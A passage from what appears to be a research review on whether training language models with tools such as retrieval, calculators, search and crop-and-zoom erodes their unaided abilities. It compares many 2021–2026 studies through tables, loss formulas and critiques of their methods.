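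Zhao and colleagues' results on the same measure are mixed, which makes the advantage look less dependable. Without the knowledge base, their two smallest models scored above their controls (14.9 against 10.7, and 11.3 against 10.1), while their two largest scored below (10.4 against 14.4, and 12.8 against 14.0). Their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they used different prompts, different people and a different judge model. If vagueness explains the advantage, the advantage could be useful to someone who prefers a cautious model, but it isn't evidence that the facts are in the weights.

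### Why a developer might want the loss

Both teams treat the missing facts as evidence that their method works. They first argue that look-up lets small models compete with larger ones. With its knowledge base, Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-parameter model scored 58.1 on T-REx and 31.9 on FactScore, while Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters and no knowledge base, scored 60.5 and 34.0. Feldman and colleagues' 360-million-parameter model matched GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model from 2025. But these results compare looking up with remembering, and Feldman and colleagues used a version of SimpleQA meant to measure what models know on their own. The results therefore show what a small model can do with a good reference work.

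General language ability mostly survived. On five tests of common sense and simple science, Feldman and colleagues' web-trained model averaged 55.1 and its control 55.0. The Wikipedia-only model of the same size scored slightly below its control, at 40.6 against 41.8, but guessing would give 30.7, so these scores left little room to detect a difference. The contrast with Samuel and colleagues' LAMBADA results may be due to what each method supplied, since a paraphrase covers the whole passage, while a look-up covers one fact and leaves the model to follow the rest of the text. This is a guess, because the two groups used different tests.

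The other argument for look-up is that it gives developers more control over what the model says. Each entry in Feldman and colleagues' knowledge base points to a source document, so a developer can check where a claim came from and correct it by editing the entry. Correcting a fact in the weights requires further training, which can disturb other facts.

Deletion offers the clearest demonstration. TOFU, a benchmark for making models forget, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The developer trains a model on all of them and then has to remove some of the authors, who made up 5% of the data in these experiments. Ideally, the model then behaves just like one that never saw those authors. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama to look the authors up, and then deleted the relevant entries. A statistical test could no longer distinguish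 the model from one trained without those authors, and its other abilities were intact. In their comparison, negative preference optimization, which trains a model away from the unwanted answers, also made the model forget, but it damaged the model's knowledge of the authors it was supposed to keep. Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with their 360-million-parameter model and got the same result.

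Deletion is easier in TOFU than it would be in practice. The authors it covers are fictional, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the knowledge base contained everything about them. A real person appears in many documents, in different words, and annotation will miss some of those mentions. Feldman and colleagues' model still completed a third of the T-REx statements without its knowledge base. Deleting an entry would not affect whichever of those completions rely on facts in the weights, so these models still retain too much for someone who needs reliable deletion.

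Relying on a knowledge base also changes where errors come from. Feldman and colleagues examined 45 wrong answers on PopQA. In one, the model was asked who wrote *Rage* and named Bob Woodward, who wrote a book of that title, but the question meant Jonathan Kellerman's. Of the 45 errors, 32 occurred because the search returned the wrong fact, 12 because the model never made the right look-up, and only one because the model mishandled a correct fact.

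### Adding retrieval only when the model is in use

A developer can also pretrain a model in the ordinary way and give it retrieved passages only when it is in use. Switching retrieval off then restores exactly the original model, but this approach may not keep all the benefit of building retrieval into pretraining.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, pretrained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model five retrieved passages with every question and varied the amount of text available for retrieval. From tests on nine benchmarks, they fitted a formula for the loss, which here is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability:

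L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in pretraining and R the number of tokens in the store. P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, which falls as the model or its training data grows. Everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval, and C, δ, ζ and η are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Smaller models gain more if δ is positive, and models trained on little text for their size gain more if ζ is positive. Both constants were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. The exceptions, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, mainly test reasoning.

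The formula had an average error of 6.3% on combinations of model size and training data that weren't used to fit it. The error rose to 11% for new model sizes, so the formula is safer for filling in gaps between tested combinations than for predicting how much larger models would perform.

Because the gain grows with the logarithm of the store's size, most of it comes from the first part of the store. A store with one token per parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed, although they tested stores up to 20 times that size. For a model with a billion parameters, this is a billion tokens, or roughly four gigabytes of text, which is easy to store.

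They also filled the store with text that the model had already seen in pretraining. For models with 728 million parameters or more, this produced 72–92% of the gain that new text did. Ordinary pretraining evidently leaves many facts unlearned or hard to recall, even when the model has no tool to use. Matched controls are therefore a low standard for comparison, and the loss from building look-up into pretraining adds to what any model of that size fails to retain.

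Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small models, but larger and better-trained models gained more in accuracy on most of the multiple-choice tests. Retrieved text can make the correct answer more probable in a small model without making it the model's first choice. The figures of 91% and 72–92% both refer to the probability of the correct answer, so they may not hold for accuracy.

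Feldman and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly by giving their matched control four Wikipedia passages with each question but no special training. The control scored 42.5 on TriviaQA and 86.4 on T-REx, above the limited-memory model's 36.9 and 54.5. The limited-memory model scored higher on PopQA (50.6 against 33.9) and SimpleQA (21.7 against 15.3). The control's T-REx score may be inflated, because the benchmark's statements come from Wikipedia and a retrieved passage can contain the missing words verbatim.

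On this evidence, a developer who only wants accurate answers has little reason to accept worse recall. The control with retrieval does about as well overall, and it can still answer from memory if retrieval fails. Loss masking is mainly useful for rare facts, for small models and above all for deletion, because adding retrieval only when the model is used leaves every memorised fact in the weights.

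### RETRO without its retrieval

The best evidence against a large loss comes from RETRO, DeepMind's retrieval model. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) trained it from scratch in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. With up to 7 billion parameters, it is the largest model in these experiments. RETRO splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it retrieves similar passages and the text that followed them from a huge collection, and uses these to predict the next chunk. When the researchers switched retrieval off, the models predicted text only slightly worse than ordinary transformers trained without it.

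This shows that a model pretrained with retrieval can remain usable without it. It is weaker evidence about facts, because the score averages over all the words in a text. Most words are easy to predict from grammar and context, so a model could get many more birthplaces wrong with little change in the average. An average can also hide changes like those in Samuel and colleagues' models, which got worse at facts but slightly better at syntax.

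RETRO's retrieval also helped less than a paraphrase. It searched using the chunk before the one being predicted, and it excluded passages from the same document. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, found that RETRO's gains came largely from places where the retrieved text and the test text shared tokens. Elsewhere, the model had to predict mostly from its own weights, presumably in training as well.

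In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's retrieval to an existing model with 345 million parameters. During training, they limited how many tokens a retrieved passage could share with the 64-token chunk used to find it. When the limit was 32 tokens or lower, retrieval brought little improvement. At higher limits, the model began to use the passages and its predictions improved sharply. Replacing some passages with paraphrases made this happen sooner.

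These results fit Samuel and colleagues' finding about irrelevant passages. A model learns to rely on retrieval where it is reliably useful and otherwise keeps learning for itself. RETRO probably lost little because its retrieval helped inconsistently. By the same reasoning, a better retriever could cause a larger loss, so improving the tools may not solve the problem.

### Small models and no arithmetic

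The largest models in tests that directly compare recall without look-up have 382 million parameters. RETRO was larger, but its score measures general prediction, and Singh and colleagues' models trained without retrieval. Samuel and colleagues warn that their trends could change in models with billions of parameters. Their models also fill in gaps using text on both sides, while most current models write from left to right. However, Zhao and Feldman and their colleagues found similar losses in left-to-right models.

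Whether a larger model would lose less depends on why the facts are missing. More parameters should help if small models drop facts for lack of capacity, but they won't help directly if the training objective skips the facts, because the model still isn't trained to store them. A larger model might pick up more from mentions that the annotation missed, but the existing results show no sign of the gap closing. On T-REx, Feldman and colleagues' models without their knowledge base trailed the controls by 16.5 points at 135 million parameters and 18.9 at 360 million. With web text added, the larger model still trailed by 17.2.

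All of these experiments offload facts or passages of text. None gives a model a calculator from the first step of pretraining and masks the results of its sums. A model trained that way would still see worked sums in ordinary text unless someone marked those too. Models can learn addition as a rule, so a model's failure to store offloaded facts is weak evidence that it would also fail to learn to add.

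## Experiments that teach tools to a model already trained

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a model that can already answer questions, so training it to use tools could overwrite its existing abilities. Schick and colleagues checked for this early on by testing Toolformer with its tool calls disabled. The model still completed about a third of one set of factual statements, so learning to request facts had not erased all of them from its weights.

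Their test measures only the finished model, so it can't show when in training an ability rises or falls. Blocking the tool calls may also have lowered the score by itself. Later experiments deal with both problems. In the best of them, reinforcement learning with a tool left tool-free accuracy unchanged or higher. The clearest damage comes from fine-tuning that teaches a model the names and formats of tools.

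### Scoring each checkpoint with and without the tool

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to use a crop-and-zoom tool. The model writes the coordinates of a rectangle and gets back an enlarged view of that part of the picture. Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, had no explicit training on the tool, while Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, had learned it before its release.

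The training data was 14,745 questions about images, most of them high-resolution. Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model wrote eight attempts, which scored 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise, and training made the above-average attempts more likely. There was no extra reward for calling the tool, so the model was free to answer without it.

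Ma and colleagues tested 21 checkpoints of each model, spaced evenly through training, on six benchmarks of fine visual detail. They ran each checkpoint on every benchmark twice, once without the tool or its schema and once with both.

Tool-free accuracy rose throughout training and ended at 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 68.1% for Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues also give scores of 48.4% and 53.0%, apparently for the models before training, which would put the rise at about 15 points each. Tool-available accuracy rose as well, and a simple sum connects the two:

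change in tool-available accuracy = change in tool-free accuracy + change in the gap between them

Ma and colleagues compared the two parts by adding up the size of each over all of training. The gap accounted for 30% of the total movement in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL, and tool-free accuracy accounted for the rest. In Qwen3-VL the gap shrank, because the model improved faster without the tool than with it. Anyone who saw only the rising tool-available score could easily have credited the tool with progress that the model would have shown without it.

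### What the gap is made of

A small gap can mean that the tool makes little difference, or that it helps on some questions and hurts on others. Ma and colleagues therefore split the gap into four terms, according to whether the model answers a question correctly without the tool and whether it calls the tool when it is available.

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right alone. With the tool on offer, its results change as follows:

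| Term | Right alone? | Calls the tool? | Result with the tool on offer | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call gain | No | Yes | Right | +8 |
| Schema gain | No | No | Right | +2 |
| Call harm | Yes | Yes | Wrong | −5 |
| Schema harm | Yes | No | Wrong | −3 |

The model now gets 60 + 8 + 2 − 5 − 3 = 62 questions right, so the gap is +2. A model that recovered two questions and lost none would have the same gap, but it would have much less to gain from better tool training.

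In symbols, with F for the questions that the model fails alone, S for those it gets right alone, c for a call and n for no call, the gap is

G = P(F)·P(c | F)·P(right | c, F) + P(F)·P(n | F)·P(right | n, F) − P(S)·P(c | S)·P(wrong | c, S) − P(S)·P(n | S)·P(wrong | n, S)

Each term multiplies the share of questions in the group by how often the model calls (or doesn't call) the tool on them and by how often the stated result follows. If the model in the example calls the tool on half of the 40 questions it fails alone and gets 40% of those right, its call gain is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8 questions. If its tool-free accuracy later rises to 80%, it fails only 20 questions alone. Its call gain then falls to 0.04, or 4 questions, even though it calls the tool at the same rate and with the same success on the questions it fails. A tool's benefit can therefore shrink because the model answers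 more questions correctly without it.

The harm terms fell in both models, while the gains levelled off or declined. Qwen2.5-VL mainly stopped making mistakes caused by the presence of the schema, and Qwen3-VL mainly stopped making calls that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Neither model got much better at using the tool on questions it still couldn't answer alone.

Ma and colleagues looked at 370 questions from three of the benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL had failed all of them without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed them when the tool was available. It called the tool on only 99 of them. In 52 of these cases it cropped the wrong region, and in 37 it cropped the right region but answered incorrectly. In a sample of 100 cases without a call, the researchers judged that 82 needed one.

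### A control that never had the tool

Tool-free accuracy could have risen because the models learned something from using the tool, or only because they had practised on thousands of similar questions. To find out, Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-VL ended at 64.4% and Qwen3-VL at 67.8%, both within a percentage point of the tool-trained versions. Over the 21 checkpoints, the average difference was less than 2 points for each model.

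The models didn't lose visual skill during tool training, and having the tool didn't stop them from learning what the controls learned. The result suggests that practice, rather than the tool, caused nearly all of the improvement.

Crop-and-zoom is a mild test, however, because the model still has to read the sign or recognise the object after zooming in. Every call therefore gives it more practice at seeing, whereas a calculator returns a finished answer. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning with a tool needn't erode a skill, but it doesn't show what happens when the tool does the whole task.

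*Tool-to-Self* (2026) applies the same measurement to another visual model. The gap between the model's accuracy with the tool and without it peaked at 6.4 points after 125 training steps, then fell to 3.6 while its task score kept rising. The paper interprets this as the model absorbing part of what the tool had contributed. Ma and colleagues' control offers a simpler explanation, since practice without a tool would also narrow the gap.

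To separate these explanations, *Tool-to-Self* tests the tool-trained model and a model trained without tools, both without tool access, and counts the questions that only the tool-trained model solves. This measure is sensible, but any two separately trained models will differ on some questions by chance, so the count means little unless it clearly exceeds the number of questions that only the other model solves.

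### What blocking calls does to a score

Ma and colleagues also tried the intermediate condition in which the schema stays in the prompt but the model can't run the tool.

| Model | No tool, no schema | Schema shown, calls forbidden | Tool available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 |

The weights are the same across each row, so the models had the skill to answer the questions behind the drops of 5.8 and 13.0 points. They failed to answer them when the prompt offered a tool they couldn't use. Qwen3-VL, which had learned the tool before release, lost more than twice as much as the other model. A stronger habit of calling the tool might explain this, though two models aren't enough to establish it.

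These drops show roughly how far a disabled-tool test can mislead. If a tool-trained model scores 10 points below its control while its calls are blocked, the blocking could account for the whole difference. The same caution applies to the pretraining experiments in which researchers suppressed the look-up marker, although those models are so different that the effect may not be the same size.

### Giving each step its own credit

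GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same credit. If a model runs a pointless search and then answers correctly, training reinforces the search along with the answer. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, tried to fix this with a method called CARL, which divides an attempt into segments:

1. **Invoke.** The model reasons and writes a piece of code, which can do arithmetic or run a search. A program executes it and adds the output to the context.
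2. **Assimilate.** The model writes a note of what matters in the output. The program then deletes the raw output and keeps the note.
3. **Commit.** The model writes its final answer.

An attempt with several calls repeats the first two segments for each call. At every boundary, a second component called a critic estimates V, the probability that the attempt will end in a correct answer. The credit for a segment is the change in V across it:

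credit = V(after) − V(before), and for the final segment, R − V(before)

R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose V starts at 0.30. A search finds the right passage and V rises to 0.75, but the model's note leaves out the requested date, so V drops to 0.40. The model then answers wrongly. The search gets a credit of +0.45, the note −0.35 and the answer −0.40. These add up to −0.30, which the whole attempt would have received as a single unit, but the useful search is no longer penalized for the bad note.

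On an easy question, V might be 0.95 both before and after a search. The search then receives almost no reward, so training does little to encourage it, even without an explicit penalty on calls. This depends on the critic accurately estimating what the model can do alone, so Kumar and colleagues first trained it on the model's own attempts with and without tools. Given one question that the original 7-billion-parameter model could answer unaided and one that it couldn't, the critic ranked the pair correctly 93% of the time.

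Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 170,000 questions. Some were grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and the rest required facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version, giving neither access to tools.

| Test without tools | 7B before | 7B after | 3B before | 3B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
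| GSM8K (word problems) | 91.6 | 91.4 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74.2 | 74.3 | 65.8 | 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.7 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 6.82 | 6.84 | 8.41 | 8.39 |

No score moved by more than 0.3 points, which is strong evidence against broad damage. The GSM8K result is weaker evidence about arithmetic than it appears, because the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.5% with tools, practically the same as without them, so offloading the work brought little benefit. Its training also included GSM8K problems, which could have made up for some loss. A harder test would use long multiplications, where a calculator makes a large difference and a model might stop attempting the calculation itself.

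### Forcing a useless call

Kumar and colleagues also made the trained models call a tool and then replaced the tool's output. They used 200 of the Wikipedia questions that the original model had answered correctly without tools at least once in five tries.

| What the tool returned | 7B | 3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal search results | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| Nothing | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| A passage about something else | 79.5 | 71.5 |
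| Garbled text | 78.0 | 69.5 |

When the search returned nothing, the larger model still answered 83% of the questions, which it must have done from its weights. This partly fills a gap in the earlier comparison, because the questions cover the kinds of facts that the model had learned to search for. Irrelevant and garbled text caused more errors than no text at all. The model had the same knowledge in its weights in each case, so the extra errors probably came from distraction.

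Kumar and colleagues conclude that teaching tool use with segment-level credit doesn't make models dependent on tools. Their results support this for CARL, but they don't report these two tests for any other training method, so something other than the credit scheme may have protected the models. Ma and colleagues' models kept their tool-free accuracy under plain GRPO. CARL's training also penalized drifting too far from the original model, which guards against overwriting existing abilities under any credit scheme.

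### Charging for needless calls

A more direct way to keep a model in practice is to make unnecessary calls costly. Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, did this for Qwen2.5 models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the share that fail serves as a measure of difficulty. If that share is below 0.8, meaning that at least four attempts succeed, the correct attempts pay a penalty proportional to

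sin(π/2 · N/4)

where N is the number of calls, up to a limit of four. One call costs 0.38 of the maximum penalty, two cost 0.71, three cost 0.92 and four cost all of it. The first call is the most expensive, which pushes the model towards making none. On harder problems, calls are free.

Subtracting this penalty directly from the reward can discourage correct reasoning. When all 16 attempts are correct, their rewards differ only because of the number of calls, so GRPO gives negative credit to right answers that used more calls than average. In one of Fang and Sun's runs, training collapsed. They solved this by calculating the credit for calls separately and keeping it smaller than the credit for correctness. If every attempt is right, the limit on the call credit shrinks to almost zero.

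With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model's interpreter calls on GSM8K fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. It was therefore solving nearly all of these problems without the interpreter it had trained with. On AIME 2024, a much harder set of competition problems, it still made 1.45 calls per problem, down from 2.02.

Much of this large apparent gain in unaided skill is probably the model learning to answer in the expected form. Fang and Sun score the original model at 61.9% on GSM8K without tools, but Kumar and colleagues score the same model at 91.6%. The difference must come from the test conditions, such as the prompt or the required answer format. It is safer to conclude that the model's skill at word problems survived.

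Fang and Sun also set the call budget to zero. If the model tried to run code, it received a message that its budget was used up and that it should continue by reasoning. AdaTIR then scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than a model trained with the same tool but no penalty. They take this as proof that the model had internalized the reasoning. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the lead is only one or two problems. The prompt also still offered the interpreter, and Ma and colleagues' figures show that an unusable tool can lower a model's score by more than 4.8 points. A model that rarely calls the tool loses less when calls are refused, so AdaTIR could have scored higher without being better at mathematics.

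The penalty can also make the model skip tool calls it needs. Fang and Sun sorted the errors that only one of the two models made. On GSM8K, 91.6% of those made by AdaTIR came from attempting a calculation without the tool and getting it wrong, compared with 32.8% for the model without the penalty. AdaTIR made few errors on GSM8K overall, but a tool call could have prevented most of them.

The method reduced search calls much less. When Fang and Sun applied it to a 3-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions, calls fell only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. They note that this training stopped early and that factual questions need outside help more often. The second reason fits the earlier contrast between facts and arithmetic.

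### Real damage from learning tool names

A method called ToolGen shows how badly tool training can go. It adds a new token to the model's vocabulary for every tool, so the model chooses a tool by writing a single token. For a library of nearly 47,000 online services, this enlarges the vocabulary of Llama-3-8B by more than a third. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the resulting model and the paper's own alternative on six general benchmarks. The alternative writes each tool as a sequence of two tokens from a shared set. Tools with related uses can share a token, and about 2,000 new tokens cover the whole library.

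| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B | ToolGen | ToolWeaver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 62.19 | 23.52 | 41.93 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 81.10 | 62.17 | 78.20 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 79.43 | 60.07 | 74.54 |
| HellaSwag | 60.07 | 31.60 | 51.19 |
| OpenBookQA (simple science) | 45.00 | 31.00 | 38.40 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 73.09 | 54.85 | 65.98 |
| Average | 66.81 | 43.87 | 58.37 |

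ToolGen's average fell by 23 points. The actual loss of ability is greater, because guessing gets many of these questions right. On MMLU, where each question has four options, ToolGen's score of 23.52 is no better than chance. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.34 to 104.54.

Disuse is a poor explanation for ToolGen's losses. If the model had lost skills because tools had taken them over, the losses should be concentrated in what the tools do. But ToolGen got much worse at working out what a pronoun refers to and at predicting the next word of an article, and the services in its library, such as weather reports and a reader for Thai driving licences, do neither.

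Interference is a better explanation. Training adjusts the network until tens of thousands of new tokens appear in the right places, and this disturbs ordinary language, which uses many of the same weights. Fang and colleagues also say the new tokens probably caused the rise in perplexity. Their results support this, since their method adds far fewer tokens and lost 8.4 points instead of 23.

The new tokens can raise perplexity by taking probability away from ordinary words, even if the rest of the network is unchanged. That alone would not change an MMLU score, which is usually computed by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, because all four would fall in proportion and keep their order. A fall to chance on MMLU therefore suggests that training also changed the weights the model uses to work out the answer.

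The table includes no control model that learned the same tools without new tokens, so it can't show how much damage ordinary fine-tuning would have done. Fang and colleagues did train a version that names tools in ordinary words, but they used it only to compare how well models choose and use tools. ToolWeaver still lost 8.4 points, so a much smaller vocabulary doesn't remove the problem.

Fine-tuning on tool calls can harm a model's other abilities even without a large new vocabulary. *Factored Agents* fine-tuned models to write correctly formatted calls for airline and retail tools, using 11,241 synthetic examples. A 7-billion-parameter model got clearly worse at GSM8K, while its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell much less. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no change on either. Booking flights is not a substitute for doing arithmetic, so this loss also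 looks like interference. The paper's explanation is that memorizing formats weakens a model's ability to learn from its context. The experiment had no control model trained on other text, so the loss could also be a general effect of narrow fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning may do less harm to a model's tool-free abilities because it trains the model on answers that the model wrote itself, including correct answers reached without a tool. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of calls pushes the model towards text it would rarely have written. This is a plausible explanation of why these results differ from those of Ma and Kumar and their colleagues, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of training on the same tools while measuring tool-free accuracy before and after.

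Later training can overwrite tool skills as well. In *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs*, models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters learned one arithmetic operation after another. Some learned to give the answer and others to write a call such as ADD(23, 35). Both groups forgot earlier operations as they learned new ones, and larger models didn't reliably forget less. Mixing stored examples of the old operations into later training largely prevented this forgetting in the models that wrote calls. Developers could protect unaided arithmetic in the same way, by mixing in problems that the model must solve without a tool.

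### Search agents without search

Evidence on models trained to search is weaker because most of it lacks a score from before the training. *REDSearcher* (2026) compares several search agents with their tools removed, and the REDSearcher agent scores lowest. The paper treats this as a sign that the agent relies less on memorized facts. It could equally mean that the agent's base model knew less to begin with, so the result doesn't establish a loss.

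Other agents do well without search. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 had every search tool removed and still answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only 20.4% without search but gained 49.4 points with it. A model trained to search can evidently still hold a great deal of knowledge in its weights, though some of these answers may come from benchmark questions that leaked into the training text.

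Search-R1, an open method that rewards a model for correct answers while it can search, would be a particularly good subject for a test without tools. *AdaSearch* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way searched on every query, so by the end of training it got no practice at answering from memory. The paper compares it with a model trained by reinforcement learning without search, which was less accurate. But the first model was searching while the second answered from memory, so the comparison can't show whether the first model forgot anything.

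The strongest claim of loss comes from a Stanford student project by Bohacek and Zhang. They write that when reinforcement learning rewards only the final result, a model learns to hand work to its tool, and that capability "fully collapses" once the tool is gone. They say this pressure is greatest in small models. This conflicts with the results for crop-and-zoom and CARL, although those models were not very large either. A collapse without the tool also shows that training overwrote an ability only if the model could do the task before training.

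### Withdrawing help during training

If constant access to a tool keeps a model from practising, a trainer could remove the tool in stages. The closest experiments withdraw written help from the prompt instead. *SKILL0* (2026) starts reinforcement learning with a set of skill files, which contain guidance for the task, and reduces the number allowed at each stage according to

M(s) = N · (N_S − s) / (N_S − 1)

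N is the number of files at the start, N_S is the number of stages and s is the current stage. With six files and four stages, the model is allowed six files, then four, then two, then none. At regular intervals, the trainer tests the model with and without each file to see which still help, and uses the results to choose which to keep. The same test would work for a calculator.

Gradual removal isn't always better than sudden removal. *ARC* (2026) trains models with instructions about which strategy to follow and removes the instructions when the models are in use. Models that kept the instructions throughout training performed best, perhaps because the instructions made it easier to compare attempts that followed the same strategy. Models that lost them more and more often during training came second, and those that lost them at random 20% of the time came last. Removing a tool may have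 different effects, because a tool supplies results as well as guidance.

*Tool-to-Self* trains a model to produce for itself what the tool would have shown, but only where the image contains the necessary detail at the resolution the model receives. To check this, it reruns the tool on the image at that resolution. If the detail is lost, training can't teach the model to see it without the tool. A model likewise can't learn to do without a search engine for news that appeared after its training.

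## Behavioural tests with the tool at hand

A model can keep an ability through tool training but not use it when offered a tool. In Ma and colleagues' crop-and-zoom experiment, one model's score fell 13 points when the prompt described a tool it couldn't run. Other researchers have looked for this kind of loss by testing finished models with and without a tool.

### Counting needless calls

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define the tool overuse rate as

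O = α · β

where α is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool when it has one. They measured the rate for two open models on GSM8K and on harder problems adapted from MATH, a set of competition questions. Dividing O by the models' tool-free accuracy gives an estimate of β.

| Model and test | Right without tools (α) | Overuse rate (O) | Calls on questions it can do alone (β) |
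| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.3% | 66.2% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 50.6% | 30.3% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 53.0% | 35.6% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 17.3% | 12.5% | 72% |

Mistral-7B has its lowest overuse rate on MATH only because it can solve few of the problems. It calls a tool on nearly three-quarters of those it can solve. The overuse rate measures wasted calls well, but it is a poor way to compare how readily weak and strong models call tools.

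Qian and colleagues also tested two agent systems built on GPT models on 50 GSM8K questions that need no tools, with instructions to use tools only when necessary. XAgent made 44 calls, 35 of them to its file system, and AgentGPT made 16 calls to write code. In one case, AgentGPT wrote the code after it had produced the answer. Both systems took about ten times as long as GPT alone.

A needless call doesn't always replace the model's own work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a large Qwen model running Python to check results it had already worked out. The overuse rate includes such checks, even though the model has just used the ability in question and the check might have caught a mistake.

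In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) looked at how tool calls affect accuracy. They tested 16 models on GSM8K with and without a Python interpreter. For each model, they classed a question as easy if the model answered it correctly in at least half of eight attempts without the tool, and as hard otherwise.

| Model | Easy, alone | Easy, with tool | Calls per easy question | Hard, alone | Hard, with tool | Calls per hard question |
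| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 | 98.0 | 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 | 62.9 | 0.88 |
| ReTool-32B | 98.1 | 91.8 | 3.09 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 2.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 97.6 | 0.56 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 39.4 | 0.70 | 23.2 | 8.9 | 0.58 |

Gemini 3 calls the tool about equally often on the hard and easy questions, although the tool raises its score by 51 points on the hard ones and lowers it by 11 on the easy ones. ReTool-32B, which learned to use Python through reinforcement learning, makes about three calls per question and gains nothing from them in either group.

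The way Zeng and colleagues chose the questions probably inflates the drops. A question counts as easy because the model did well on it without the tool, and some of those good results were luck. If the tool-free scores come from the same eight attempts used to classify the questions, as they appear to, fresh attempts would score a little lower even without a tool. This could explain Qwen3-8B's loss of 1.6 points but not Llama-3.2-3B's loss of 49. Llama-3.2-3B also got worse on the hard questions, where the same effect would raise its score, so it seems to handle the tool badly on any question.

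### Why models call when they needn't

For a finer measure of ability, Zeng and colleagues had models answer each question 1,024 times without tools. With tools available, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question on those it had got right more than 90% of the time, but often made none on those it had got right less than 20% of the time. The same model made only 0.56 calls per easy question in the first experiment, so call rates evidently depend a good deal on the set-up.

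Zeng and colleagues give two explanations. One is that models misjudge what they know, which the paper names a "knowledge epistemic illusion". The other concerns training. A model that maximizes its reward should call a tool only if

P(right with tool) − P(right alone) > (λ / R) · (cost of calling − cost of answering alone)

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. If training rewards only the final answer, λ is zero, and a call pays off even when it raises the chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its rounds of tool calls per competition problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Charging for calls reversed the trend, as it did in Fang and Sun's experiments.

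Another remedy is direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Zeng and colleagues marked answers with zero or one tool call as preferred and answers with many as rejected. This cut ReTool-32B's calls by 82.8% and raised its accuracy by about 3 points, but cut Qwen3-8B's calls by only 22.7%.

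Qian and colleagues fine-tuned models on worked solutions that explain, step by step, why a tool is or isn't necessary. On GSM8K, tool overuse fell from 66.2% to 37.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 30.3% to 15.8% for Mistral-7B. On MATH, Llama's rate barely changed.

### Reading the need for a tool from the hidden state

Counting calls can't establish whether a model misjudges its own ability. The model might register that a question is easy and call the tool anyway. To find out, researchers look at the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. A probe is a small classifier that they train on these numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. It computes

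p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If such a simple formula can predict a property of unseen examples, the hidden state must contain information about that property in an accessible form.

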